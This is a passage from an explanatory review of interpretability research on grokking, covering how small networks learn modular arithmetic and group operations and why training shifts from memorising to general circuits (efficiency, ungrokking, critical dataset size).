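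Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embedding. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the ordinary transformer got them all right. For each isolated circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

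The same network had three further circles, which put numbers that were opposite each other on the other circles close together. On their own, these three circles gave only 16.7% accuracy and contributed little to the answers, even though they look as if they could make up for the pizza algorithm's weakness. The researchers suspect that they were useful only early in training. Finding a tidy structure in the embedding therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it, so ablations are needed to check.

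Zhong and colleagues tested networks between the two designs by varying how much of the normal attention they kept. The trained networks switched quite sharply from the pizza method to the clock method as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use the clock method on some frequencies and the pizza method on others.

However, most of the networks fitted neither the clock nor the pizza description, the two algorithms that people understand best. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings circular enough to pass the researchers' strict test. Other embeddings formed lines or twisted curves in three dimensions, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

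### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one more general procedure. The two had looked like a counterexample to universality, the idea that different networks trained on the same task end up with similar solutions. Researchers often hope for universality because what they learn from one network would then help with the next.

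The starting point is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. The only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and remainder 3 when divided by 5, is 8. Someone could therefore add modulo 15 by adding modulo 3, adding modulo 5, and finding the one number that fits both results. Numbers that leave the same remainder form a set called a coset, and the answer is the number in both cosets.

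This can't work exactly for 113, which is prime and has no smaller factors to use. But a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds strongly to only some numbers, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. These numbers are close together on that frequency's circle, though they may be far apart in ordinary counting. Several frequencies give overlapping sets, and only the right answer lies near the middle of all of them.

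The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks *m* of them at random for addition modulo *n*, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction *δ* of its own score, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

For a modulus *n* of 113, a probability of one half and a margin of one tenth, the formula gives four frequencies. For a modulus of one million it gives only twelve, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of *n*. In the paper's experiments, the number of learned frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically, in transformers with either kind of attention and in simpler networks without attention.

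The one exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every possible frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduced the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

They also describe the neurons differently from Nanda and colleagues. They found that the input to a first-layer neuron is well described by a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, without any products of the two. The two descriptions need not conflict, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of them.

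The evidence for approximate cosets covers many moduli, random starts and training settings, and networks up to four layers deep. It is less clear what this evidence establishes, because the common algorithm is a loose template in which the network uses a few frequencies and combines neurons that each narrow down the answer. The clock and pizza algorithms both fit this template, but they make different mistakes when only one circle is left, so predicting those mistakes still requires knowing which one the network uses.

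A follow-up by largely the same team, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), claims that the clock does not occur naturally at all. The team examined the shape that the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency form over all possible sums. The clock should produce a circle because it keeps only the summed angle, while the pizza should produce a filled disc because its midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. They found a disc in both kinds of transformer, including the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a clock.

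They supported this with 703 trained networks of each of four designs. Their main measure compares where the neurons respond most strongly. By that measure the two kinds of transformer were very similar, with a distance between them only 12% of the largest distance between any two designs. The design that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together was the clear outlier. Its neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which preserves both angles separately. The pizza's disc is a flattened version of this torus.

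This is strong evidence that the published clock was at least partly a pizza, but it does not show that the two transformers are the same. When the team used one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how sensitive the logits are to each of the two inputs, the distance between the transformers was 57% of the largest distance. The team also reports in the appendix that some neurons in the ordinary transformer receive product terms, which attention must have supplied. These networks trained on 90% of all sums, compared with 30% for Nanda and colleagues, so the results may not apply to a network that had to generalise from much less data.

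In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) got a different result from an image generator trained to add modulo 23. Given pictures of two letters that stood for numbers, it had to draw the letter for their sum. The training data included either both *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* or neither, so the model could not answer a held-out sum by reversing a memorised one. It again represented the numbers as waves at a few frequencies. The inputs to its neurons' nonlinear function were mostly products of the waves in *a* and *b*, with the signs that the identities require, and the separate waves had largely disappeared. This is what one would expect from a clock in which attention multiplies the waves. So although the clock may be rare in the transformers that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained, something very like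 it seems to arise in this image generator.

### How imperfect neurons give the right answer

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why so many imprecise neurons add up to a reliable answer, a question the findings above leave partly unanswered. They studied a simple network without attention, which adds the two inputs and passes the result through one layer of 512 neurons. They mostly trained it on every sum modulo 23, with nothing held out, so this part of their work explains how a network can represent addition but not how it generalises from a sample.

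Each neuron settles on one frequency *w*, and on a phase *φ*, which says where its wave starts. The wave in its output weights has exactly twice the phase of the wave in its input weights. If we replace the ReLU by a square, which makes the algebra manageable, the neuron's contribution to the score of answer *c* is proportional to

cos²(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) + 2cos(*wc*+2*φ*) + cos(*w*(*a*+*b*+*c*)+4*φ*)].

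Only the first term in the square brackets points to the right answer. The other two are noise, and only they depend on the neuron's phase. In the trained network, the phases at each frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so the noise terms cancelled when the network added the neurons' contributions. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

The factor in front does not cancel. It is the factor that weakens the pizza, now squared, and it gives some wrong answers higher scores than other wrong answers. If all frequencies are equally strong, then up to a common scale each answer *c* starts at −1 and gains *p*/2 if *c* = *a* + *b*, *p*/4 if *c* = 2*a*, and *p*/4 if *c* = 2*b*, where *p* is the modulus. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer, 1, scores 2.5. The answers 6 (twice 3) and 3 (twice 5, minus 7) score 0.75, and the other four score −1. The pure clock in the earlier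 table had no such higher-scoring wrong answers. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights can make its lead as large as needed.

He and colleagues tested whether squaring was a fair substitute for the ReLU by swapping the function in an already trained network. With squares, absolute values or fourth powers in place of the ReLU, the network still got every sum right. With the plain input or its cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing. The theory explains the difference because the evenly spread phases cancel the part of a function that changes sign when its input does, and the plain input and its cube consist only of that part.

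### Multiplication in disguise

Researchers who looked for a similar algorithm in networks that multiply found all frequencies instead of a few, so multiplication seemed to need a different and messier solution. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one suitable base. Modulo 7, the base can be 3:

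| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remainder modulo 7** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Each nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, and the exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. We can multiply 3 by 5 by adding their exponents, 1 and 5, to get 6. The powers repeat after six steps, so 6 counts as 0 and the answer is 3⁰ = 1. This is correct, because 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. Multiplying these numbers modulo 7 is therefore equivalent to adding their exponents modulo 6.

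Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues, with the same settings, to multiply modulo 113. No frequency stood out when the numbers were in their usual order, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. When the numbers were ordered by their exponents as powers of a fixed base, four frequencies stood out, and 496 neurons each had more than 85% of their variation at one of the four. A smooth wave over the exponents looks like noise in the usual order because neighbouring numbers can have very different exponents.

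So the addition algorithm seems to extend to multiplication, although the evidence is thinner. Nguyen describes patterns in the weights and activations, without the ablations that made the case for addition persuasive. About 80% of random starts gave this solution, and the rest are unexplained. The result is still a good reason for caution when a search for structure fails, because the structure may be visible only in the right order. Nothing in the weights indicated which order to use. Nguyen knew it from the mathematics of the task, and we have no such guide for most of what a language model does.

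### Permutations and incomplete explanations

Addition and multiplication are both examples of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The permutations (rearrangements) of five objects form a group with 120 members, in which order matters. Swapping the first two objects and then reversing the last four gives a different result from reversing first and then swapping. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups.

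Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that replaces angles with matrices, which are grids of numbers that can be multiplied together. Each member of a group can be represented by a matrix so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The network multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b* and compares the product with the matrix for each answer *c*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the comparison gives the familiar cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). Chughtai and colleagues found the matrices in the weights and supported their explanation with ablations. They concluded that every network draws on the same family of circuits, but that which ones it learns, and in which order, is arbitrary.

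Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reached a different conclusion. They studied networks trained on permutations of five and six objects and found circuits based on cosets. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that move object 1 to place 2. Suppose *a* moves object 1 to place 4, and *b* moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2. Then the combination moves object 1 to place 2, which rules out four fifths of the 120 possible answers for five objects. A few more facts like this identify the answer, so the network doesn't need to multiply whole matrices.

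Both groups of researchers could find support in similar networks because the two explanations overlap. A permutation can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones, in which a one in row 2, column 1 means that object 1 goes to place 2. That entry is one exactly when the permutation belongs to a particular coset. A network that tracks cosets will therefore have entries of these matrices throughout its weights, and removing them will damage it, so neither observation shows that the network multiplies the matrices.

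McCracken and colleagues regard the coset result as a refutation of the matrix algorithm. They have a stake in this, since they propose that networks use cosets or something close to them, and they conjecture that this is true for all groups. Their evidence so far comes from modular addition and permutations, and they acknowledge that they did not test the many groups in between.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, identified a further circuit in networks of this kind and tested their explanation more strictly, by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The network is small enough that one can find its exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The proof is useful because it must take less computation than that, which it can do only by relying on the explanation. An explanation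 that accounts for 95% of the variance may still miss something important, because the other 5% could be concentrated on the inputs where the right answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. A proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, so it can guarantee high accuracy only if the explanation covers nearly everything that affects the answers.

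## What changes inside the network during the delay before it generalises?

Once researchers know how a finished network works, they can look for the same computation in earlier versions of it. Nanda and colleagues did this with their modular addition network, looking for a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly during training and foreshadows a sudden change in performance. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea of a progress measure to work by Barak and colleagues on a different toy task, sparse parity. Barak's team started from a theory of what training should amplify, while Nanda's team started from the algorithm they had found, which adds numbers as angles at five key frequencies.

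### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures split the network's logits into waves and delete some of them. Restricted loss keeps only the waves that the addition algorithm uses, at the five key frequencies, and measures how good the resulting answers are. When it falls, the circuit for addition is improving, even if the network as a whole still gets unseen sums wrong.

Nanda and colleagues calculated excluded loss by deleting the key frequencies, keeping everything else, and measuring the loss on the training data, where a network can succeed either by memorising or by adding. A memorising solution should be spread over all 56 frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should do little damage. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network can answer the training sums without the addition circuit. If excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network has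 come to depend on the circuit for sums it had memorised.

The two measures divide the training run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memorisation** | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| **Circuit formation** | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | rises | starts to fall |
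| **Cleanup** | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely change, but the network gradually shifts from memorisation to a general circuit for answering the training sums. That circuit is largely in place before test accuracy jumps. The jump comes during cleanup, while weight decay removes the memorised components, which are no longer needed. The sum of the squared weights falls slowly while the circuit forms and much faster during cleanup.

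A network can contain a working circuit and still get unseen sums wrong, because the memorised components also affect the logits for those sums, where they add only noise. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 4 points over every other answer, and memorisation adds a random amount to each of the 113 scores. If those random amounts have a standard deviation of 4, the right answer scores highest only about 7% of the time, because the noise usually lifts at least one of the 112 wrong answers above it. With a standard deviation of 2, the right answer scores highest about 30% of the time, and with a standard deviation of 1, about 90%. Accuracy can therefore rise sharply without any change in the circuit. In the real network, deleting everything except the key frequencies did improve accuracy on unseen sums before the jump, as it should if this explanation is right.

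The circuit is not quite finished when cleanup begins, since restricted loss is still falling. Cleanup can't be the only source of sudden improvement in networks. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step, so it had almost nothing to memorise. Training and test loss fell together, with no delay between them, but still in abrupt drops as the network learned to produce one digit of the answer after another. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, test performance also lagged behind training performance.

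Weight decay seems to matter from the second phase onwards. In a run without it, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the addition circuit never started to form. Networks with weaker weight decay took longer to generalise.

### A few neurons take over

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found a similar replacement on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, so the network has to learn which three positions matter. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 training examples. It fitted those examples while its accuracy on new inputs was still at chance, and much later its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

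To find out which neurons the network was using, they removed neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, the network needed a large share of its neurons. Afterwards it needed only six in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. This number fell at the same time as the test loss.

We can only guess from these numbers what the surviving neurons compute. Three values of 1 or −1 can combine in eight ways, so eight neurons can solve the task by detecting one combination each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six neurons, but they did not check whether the trained neurons match either design. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that four neurons would be enough, but the networks did not learn that solution.

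Merrill and colleagues also tracked the size of each neuron's weights. The neurons that dominated early in training grew slightly and then died out. The few that survived were almost inactive while the network was fitting its training data, then grew rapidly shortly before the jump. The researchers therefore describe grokking as a competition between a dense subnetwork, which uses many neurons, and a sparse one.

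Merrill and colleagues' account agrees with the three phases in that a general circuit replaces an earlier solution and weight decay removes what is left of it. The timing looks different. In modular addition, the circuit develops for thousands of epochs before the jump, whereas in sparse parity the important neurons begin to grow only just before it. But the size of a neuron's weights is a crude measure of progress, because small weights could already pick out the right three positions. They did not test whether the surviving neurons could solve the task on their own early in training. They compared those neurons only with the predictions of the whole network, whose accuracy was still at chance then.

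The general solution to addition uses few frequencies, but it spreads them over most of the network's 512 neurons. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights, their networks never generalised. They suspect the penalty prevented the networks from spreading the computation widely enough.

Merrill and colleagues add that the early, dense solution is "not exactly memorizing". They trained a transformer on modular addition, and before the jump its test accuracy was above chance and matched the share of test sums that appear in the training data with the two numbers swapped. On division, where order matters, accuracy before the jump was close to zero. The early solution for addition apparently already ignored the order of the two numbers.

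### Frequencies compete within each neuron

He and colleagues describe a competition on a smaller scale. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and these compete until the neuron settles on one. Using squares in place of the ReLU, and assuming small starting weights and a complete training set, they derived how fast each frequency grows within a neuron. If *α* is the size of its wave in the input weights and *β* the size in the output weights, then approximately

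d*α*/d*t* = 2*pαβ* cos *D* and d*β*/d*t* = *pα*² cos *D*,

where *p* is the modulus and *D* measures how far the output wave's phase is from twice the input wave's phase, the alignment found in trained networks. Training also pushes *D* towards zero. A frequency grows faster if it is larger and better aligned, so small early advantages build up quickly. Suppose two perfectly aligned frequencies start with sizes that differ by 10%. By these equations, when the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has grown only about tenfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery, because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins.

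One study of grokking trained a network on 75% of the sums modulo 23. After about 2,200 steps, the network had memorised the training sums and also got their reversed versions right, since its design ignores order. It got all the other held-out sums wrong. While memorising, it first learned the sums whose reversed versions were also in the training data, since appearing both ways round gave it twice as much training on them. Its accuracy on the rest of the training data temporarily dropped to zero.

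By the end of memorisation, each neuron already had a dominant frequency, mixed with noise from other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay became the main influence on the weights, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

In both accounts, weight decay removes leftovers that spoil the answers to new sums, but the accounts differ on what memorisation leaves behind. Nanda and colleagues found that their network did not use the key frequencies during memorisation, so they could treat the addition circuit as built afterwards. In He and colleagues' network, memorising produces a rough version of the general solution, which later training refines. The parameter norm keeps growing while test loss drops in He and colleagues' experiment, but shrinks throughout the circuit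 formation and cleanup phases that Nanda and colleagues describe.

The settings may explain some of this. He and colleagues used a network without attention and a much smaller modulus, and trained on a far larger share of the possible sums. Nanda and colleagues found no delay in their network when it trained on 60% or more of the sums. A falling norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a network is about to generalise.

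### Measures that don't need the answer

Nobody could have used restricted or excluded loss to monitor the addition network during its original training run, because the five key frequencies were identified from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that doesn't require choosing frequencies. It deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest resulting loss. The variant gave similar curves, but using it still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves, which was the hard part to discover.

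The measures also don't predict when the jump will come. In five runs that differed only in their random starting points, the networks had all memorised the training data by about epoch 1,400, but they formed the circuit and cleaned up at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when a network will make the jump.

The number of neurons in Merrill and colleagues' active subnetwork applies more widely, because researchers can calculate it from the training data without knowing the solution. However, it changed at the same time as test loss, so it detects the jump but does not predict it.

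Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked at how neurons share information. Three copies of the same random bit are redundant, since each one tells you everything about the others. If the third bit instead records whether the first two differ, no pair of bits reveals anything, but any two determine the third. This is called synergy. Clauw and colleagues used a single quantity that is positive for redundancy and negative for synergy:

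Ω = (*n* − 2)*H*(*Z*) + Σⱼ [*H*(*Z*ⱼ) − *H*(*Z* without *Z*ⱼ)]

Here *H* is entropy, the amount of information in bits, and *n* is the number of variables. The three copies give Ω = 1, and the other three bits give Ω = −1. In a network that learned addition modulo 97, the researchers sorted 250 neurons into ten groups and searched for the combinations of groups with the most synergy and those with the most redundancy.

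With strong weight decay, synergy rose to a peak and then fell as the network generalised. With weak weight decay, it rose, collapsed and rose again before the network generalised. Synergy showed a small early peak in settings that led to grokking, but not in settings with far too much weight decay. Clauw and colleagues propose using this peak to predict whether a network will grok, though their comparison does not address when it will. They tried only a handful of settings, with five random starts each, and say that the idea needs more models and statistical tests.

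DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far a network's weights can be compressed. A lookup table for a fifth of the sums modulo 113 needs about 17,400 bits to store its 2,554 answers, while a rule for addition is short. A network's description should therefore become longer as it memorises and shorter as it generalises. DeMoss and colleagues first rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as much as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. Without this step, random detail left over from the start of training dominates the compressed file and hides the change. They then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, and used the file size as their measure of complexity.

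Complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. Computing this measure requires only the training data and no knowledge of the algorithm, so it is the most convincing general measure for telling memorising solutions from generalising ones.

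The rise and fall in complexity depends on good compression, though. When DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights without simplifying the matrices, it disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. They also used complexity to calculate a theoretical limit on test error, but the limit was too loose to guarantee anything. A useful limit would have required compressing the network to roughly 5,000 bits. They mostly show that complexity and generalisation change together, although they call the change in complexity the central mechanism of grokking. They did not test whether complexity can be used to forecast the jump in generalisation.

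More recent work has concentrated on early signs that a network is about to generalise. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that shortly before this happens, randomly switching off neurons makes test accuracy vary more, but this measure requires test data. *ILDR* (2026) tracks how cleanly internal representations separate the possible answers, on the grounds that parameter norm usually changes too late to be useful. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) takes its warning threshold from earlier work. This is good practice, because anyone who has already seen the curves can easily pick a threshold that seems to give a warning.

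*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a forecast to give a time for each run, with a margin of error and a known rate of false alarms. It claims to meet this standard with a method based partly on parameter norm, which *ILDR* considers too late an indicator. A second indicator, which used patterns in the network's internals and needed no labels, looked promising at first but failed when retested.

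## Why does training end up preferring the general solution?

Weight decay shrinks every parameter, whichever circuit it belongs to. Yet in Nanda and colleagues' addition network, it removed the memorised components and left the addition circuit working. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the addition circuit survived because it is more efficient, meaning it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm.

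### Why norm moves from one circuit to the other

The argument has three premises:

1. Some circuits fit the training data by memorising it, and others fit it by a general method that also works on new examples.
2. The general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one.
3. Training builds the general circuit more slowly.

Nanda and colleagues had already observed such a general circuit developing slowly in networks trained on modular addition. Varma and colleagues contributed the claim about efficiency. They list the circuit's slow development among the open puzzles, and it is still unexplained.

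Training minimises the loss

*L* = cross-entropy + (*α*/2)*P*²

where the cross-entropy is the usual loss on the training answers, *P* is the parameter norm and *α* is the strength of the weight decay. Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy even when every training answer is right, but they require larger parameters, which increase the penalty. Training settles where a slight increase in the logits would save as much cross-entropy as it adds in penalty.

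If a network contains both a memorising circuit and a general one, their logits add up, and the cross-entropy on the training data depends only on the total. Training can therefore weaken the memorising circuit and strengthen the general one without changing any training answer. If the general circuit needs less weight norm to produce the same logit, this shift lowers the weight penalty. So the total loss can keep falling after all the training answers are right, as training moves the network towards the general solution.

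To put numbers on this, Varma and colleagues assume that a circuit supplying a logit of *w* has a norm of *c* × *w*^(1/*κ*), where *c* is the norm it needs for a logit of 1. The exponent allows for the way layers multiply: in a simple network with *κ* layers, doubling every parameter multiplies the output by 2^*κ*. In their main example, *c* is 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorising one, and *κ* is 1.2. Suppose the two circuits together have to supply a logit of 9:

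| Logit from the general circuit | Logit from the memorising circuit | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 156 |
| 8 | 1 | 36 |
| 9 | 0 | 39 |

The training answers are the same in all three rows. Norm moves to the general circuit until that circuit supplies eight ninths of the logit. The memorising circuit still supplies the remaining ninth, because a very small logit adds very little to the penalty. But Varma and colleagues prove that if *κ* is 2 or more, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuit.

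### A simulation with two circuits

They used the same assumptions in a simulation. Each circuit was a fixed lookup table, and training could only change how strongly each table contributed to the logits. Both tables had the right answers for the training inputs. On test inputs, the general table gave the right answer and the memorising table a wrong one.

Each table's strength was the product of two numbers, whose starting values controlled the speed of learning. The training signal for each number is proportional to the other number, so a small starting value slows learning. One number started at zero for both tables. The other started at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the general table.

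The simulation reproduced grokking. The memorising table grew strong quickly, while the general table began to grow noticeably only at about step 2,500. The general table then replaced the memorising table, and total norm fell as it did so. On a test input, the general table supplies the logit for the right answer and the memorising table supplies the logit for one wrong answer, so the network's answer becomes right when the general table's logit becomes the larger of the two.

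Varma and colleagues then removed one condition at a time. When the general table needed a norm of 4 instead of 1, which made it less efficient than the other table, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When both tables had the same starting values, the test loss fell together with the training loss. In this simulation, efficiency determines which solution training ends with, and the difference in learning speed determines whether the test loss falls later than the training loss.

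The simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, and Varma and colleagues claim no more than that. The simulation's two circuits are ready-made tables, each with its own control, whereas a real network has to learn its circuits, which may share parameters.

### The critical dataset size

So far, the general circuit's efficiency is only an assumption. Varma and colleagues derive it from the amount of training data.

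Adding one example to a training set can't, on average, make the solution a network learns more efficient, because a more efficient solution would already have had a lower loss on the smaller set. If the old solution gets the new example right, the network can keep that solution, with the same efficiency. If the old solution gets it wrong, the network has to change its parameters to fit the example, which requires a larger parameter norm.

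A general circuit gets every new example right, so its efficiency should not depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows. With only a handful of examples, memorising is presumably cheaper than building a circuit for trigonometry. Somewhere in between is the critical dataset size, at which the two are equally efficient. Above it, training should end with the general solution, and below it with memorisation. (Some tasks have so few possible inputs that even the complete table may not reach the critical size.)

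Changing the strength of weight decay, *α*, should leave the critical size the same, because *α* multiplies the penalty for both circuits equally, but it should change how long the exchange takes. Liu and colleagues derived a waiting time proportional to 1/*α* from their own explanation of grokking, so halving the weight decay would double the wait.

### Testing the efficiency claim

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions with one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113. They first measured each kind of circuit separately. To get memorising circuits, they trained networks on random labels. To get general circuits, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the waves of the trigonometric algorithm. They varied the weight decay to get networks with different norms.

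As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a given logit when they had more examples to fit, while the norm of networks that had learned the general solution did not depend on the number of examples. But the measurements varied a lot between random starts, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than general ones. Using random labels may also overstate the norm needed to memorise real sums, since a network that ignores the order of the two numbers has only about half as many answers to store.

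### Ungrokking

The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalised will lose that ability if training continues on a dataset below the critical size, because memorising then becomes more efficient than generalising. Nobody had reported this effect, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking.

The researchers trained networks to answer all 12,769 sums correctly, then continued training them on a small part of the same table. The networks still got every remaining training sum right, but when there were few enough of these, accuracy on the other sums dropped to almost zero. Plotting final accuracy against dataset size showed a sharp transition. At around 800 to 1,000 examples, some networks ended at about 70%. As predicted, changing the strength of weight decay barely changed the curve.

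Ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, the common problem of neural networks losing old abilities when they train on new material. The network saw no new material here, and the remaining sums were all consistent with the addition circuit, so fitting them did not require changing it. Ungrokking also appeared on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, and for most of these the transition point again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

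This is the best evidence for the efficiency argument. In ordinary grokking, a network might fail to generalise on a small dataset only because it hasn't learned the general circuit yet. An ungrokking network starts with the general circuit, so slow learning can't explain why it ends up memorising.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so the network might end up with a mixture of them. Its test accuracy would then rise late, but only part of the way. Varma and colleagues looked for this outcome, called semi-grokking, by training 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended this way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

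This is weaker evidence, because finding no semi-grokking would not have refuted the theory. At the critical size, the theory allows either a mixture of circuits or one circuit dominating, depending on whether *κ* is below 2. It is also unclear whether the six runs had finished. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised completely. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had produced a still more efficient general circuit, and that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more time.

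The two experiments also give different critical sizes. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, at least twice as many as the ungrokking networks needed for the same accuracy. On small datasets, networks that started from the general solution ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Training from scratch had therefore missed a better solution, as it did in Henighan and colleagues' toy model. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

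Their explanation also needs weight decay or something with a similar effect, although networks sometimes grok without any weight decay.

### The size of the network

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) gave a similar explanation slightly earlier. It describes a network as a collection of patterns learned at different speeds. The network first learns heuristics, which generalise well but may cover few cases. In division modulo 97, for example, it soon learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly raises its test accuracy above chance. Next it learns patterns that merely fit the training data. The patterns it learns most slowly generalise well and replace them.

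Davies and colleagues got curves that looked like either grokking or double descent by changing only how many examples the heuristics and the slow patterns could cover. But they assumed that training eventually prefers the slow patterns. The efficiency argument offers a reason for that preference and also accounts for the critical dataset size.

Davies and colleagues also proposed that making a network larger has much the same effect as training it for longer. They trained transformers of many widths on division modulo 97, each for 400,000 steps. The networks needed a certain width to fit the training data and a larger width to generalise. This was the first demonstration of grokking across model sizes.

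Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, combined model size with the efficiency argument. They trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. Networks of width 64 got nearly all the unseen sums right after training on about 3,000 examples, while networks of width 32 needed about 4,000. The critical dataset size therefore fell as the networks grew. The number of random labels a network could memorise rose. Together, these two limits divide the possible combinations of model size and data into four zones:

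| Amount of training data | Result |
|---|---|
| More than the network can memorise | It memorises part of the data, then generalises to some extent as training accuracy also rises |
| Between the critical size and what it can memorise | Grokking |
| Close to the critical size | Semi-grokking |
| Below the critical size, and little enough to memorise | Memorisation only |

Huang and colleagues call the behaviour in the top row progression. It has a different cause from grokking. A network that cannot memorise everything still has a high training loss, and a general circuit reduces it. Parameter norm therefore rises as the network generalises, whereas in their grokking runs it fell. (They use "ungrokking" for the bottom row, although these networks had never generalised.)

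The map also explains double descent. With 2,600 training examples, test accuracy rose with width, dropped to zero at widths of about 24 to 40, then rose again at larger widths. Networks in the 24 to 40 range could memorise all the examples, but there was too little data for training to favour the general solution. With 3,000 examples the dip was shallow, and with 4,000 or more there was none. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would bring the dip back, because it would raise the critical size without making the data harder to memorise. When they tested (*a* + *b*)² modulo 113 with 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which had not happened with plain addition.

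In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 sums with at least as many subtractions with random answers, which a network can only memorise. Networks then had to be roughly 1,570 times larger before they showed substantial accuracy on unseen sums. The researchers suggest that a similar effect could explain why some abilities appear only in large language models, but they tested only arithmetic.

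Some of their boundaries may reflect how quickly the networks learn as well as which solution training prefers. Their networks started from random weights, and the time needed to generalise grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. A narrow network that failed to generalise with 3,000 examples may have needed more training time rather than more data. Ungrokking experiments at each width would help separate the effects of speed and preference.

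### A race between memorising and generalising

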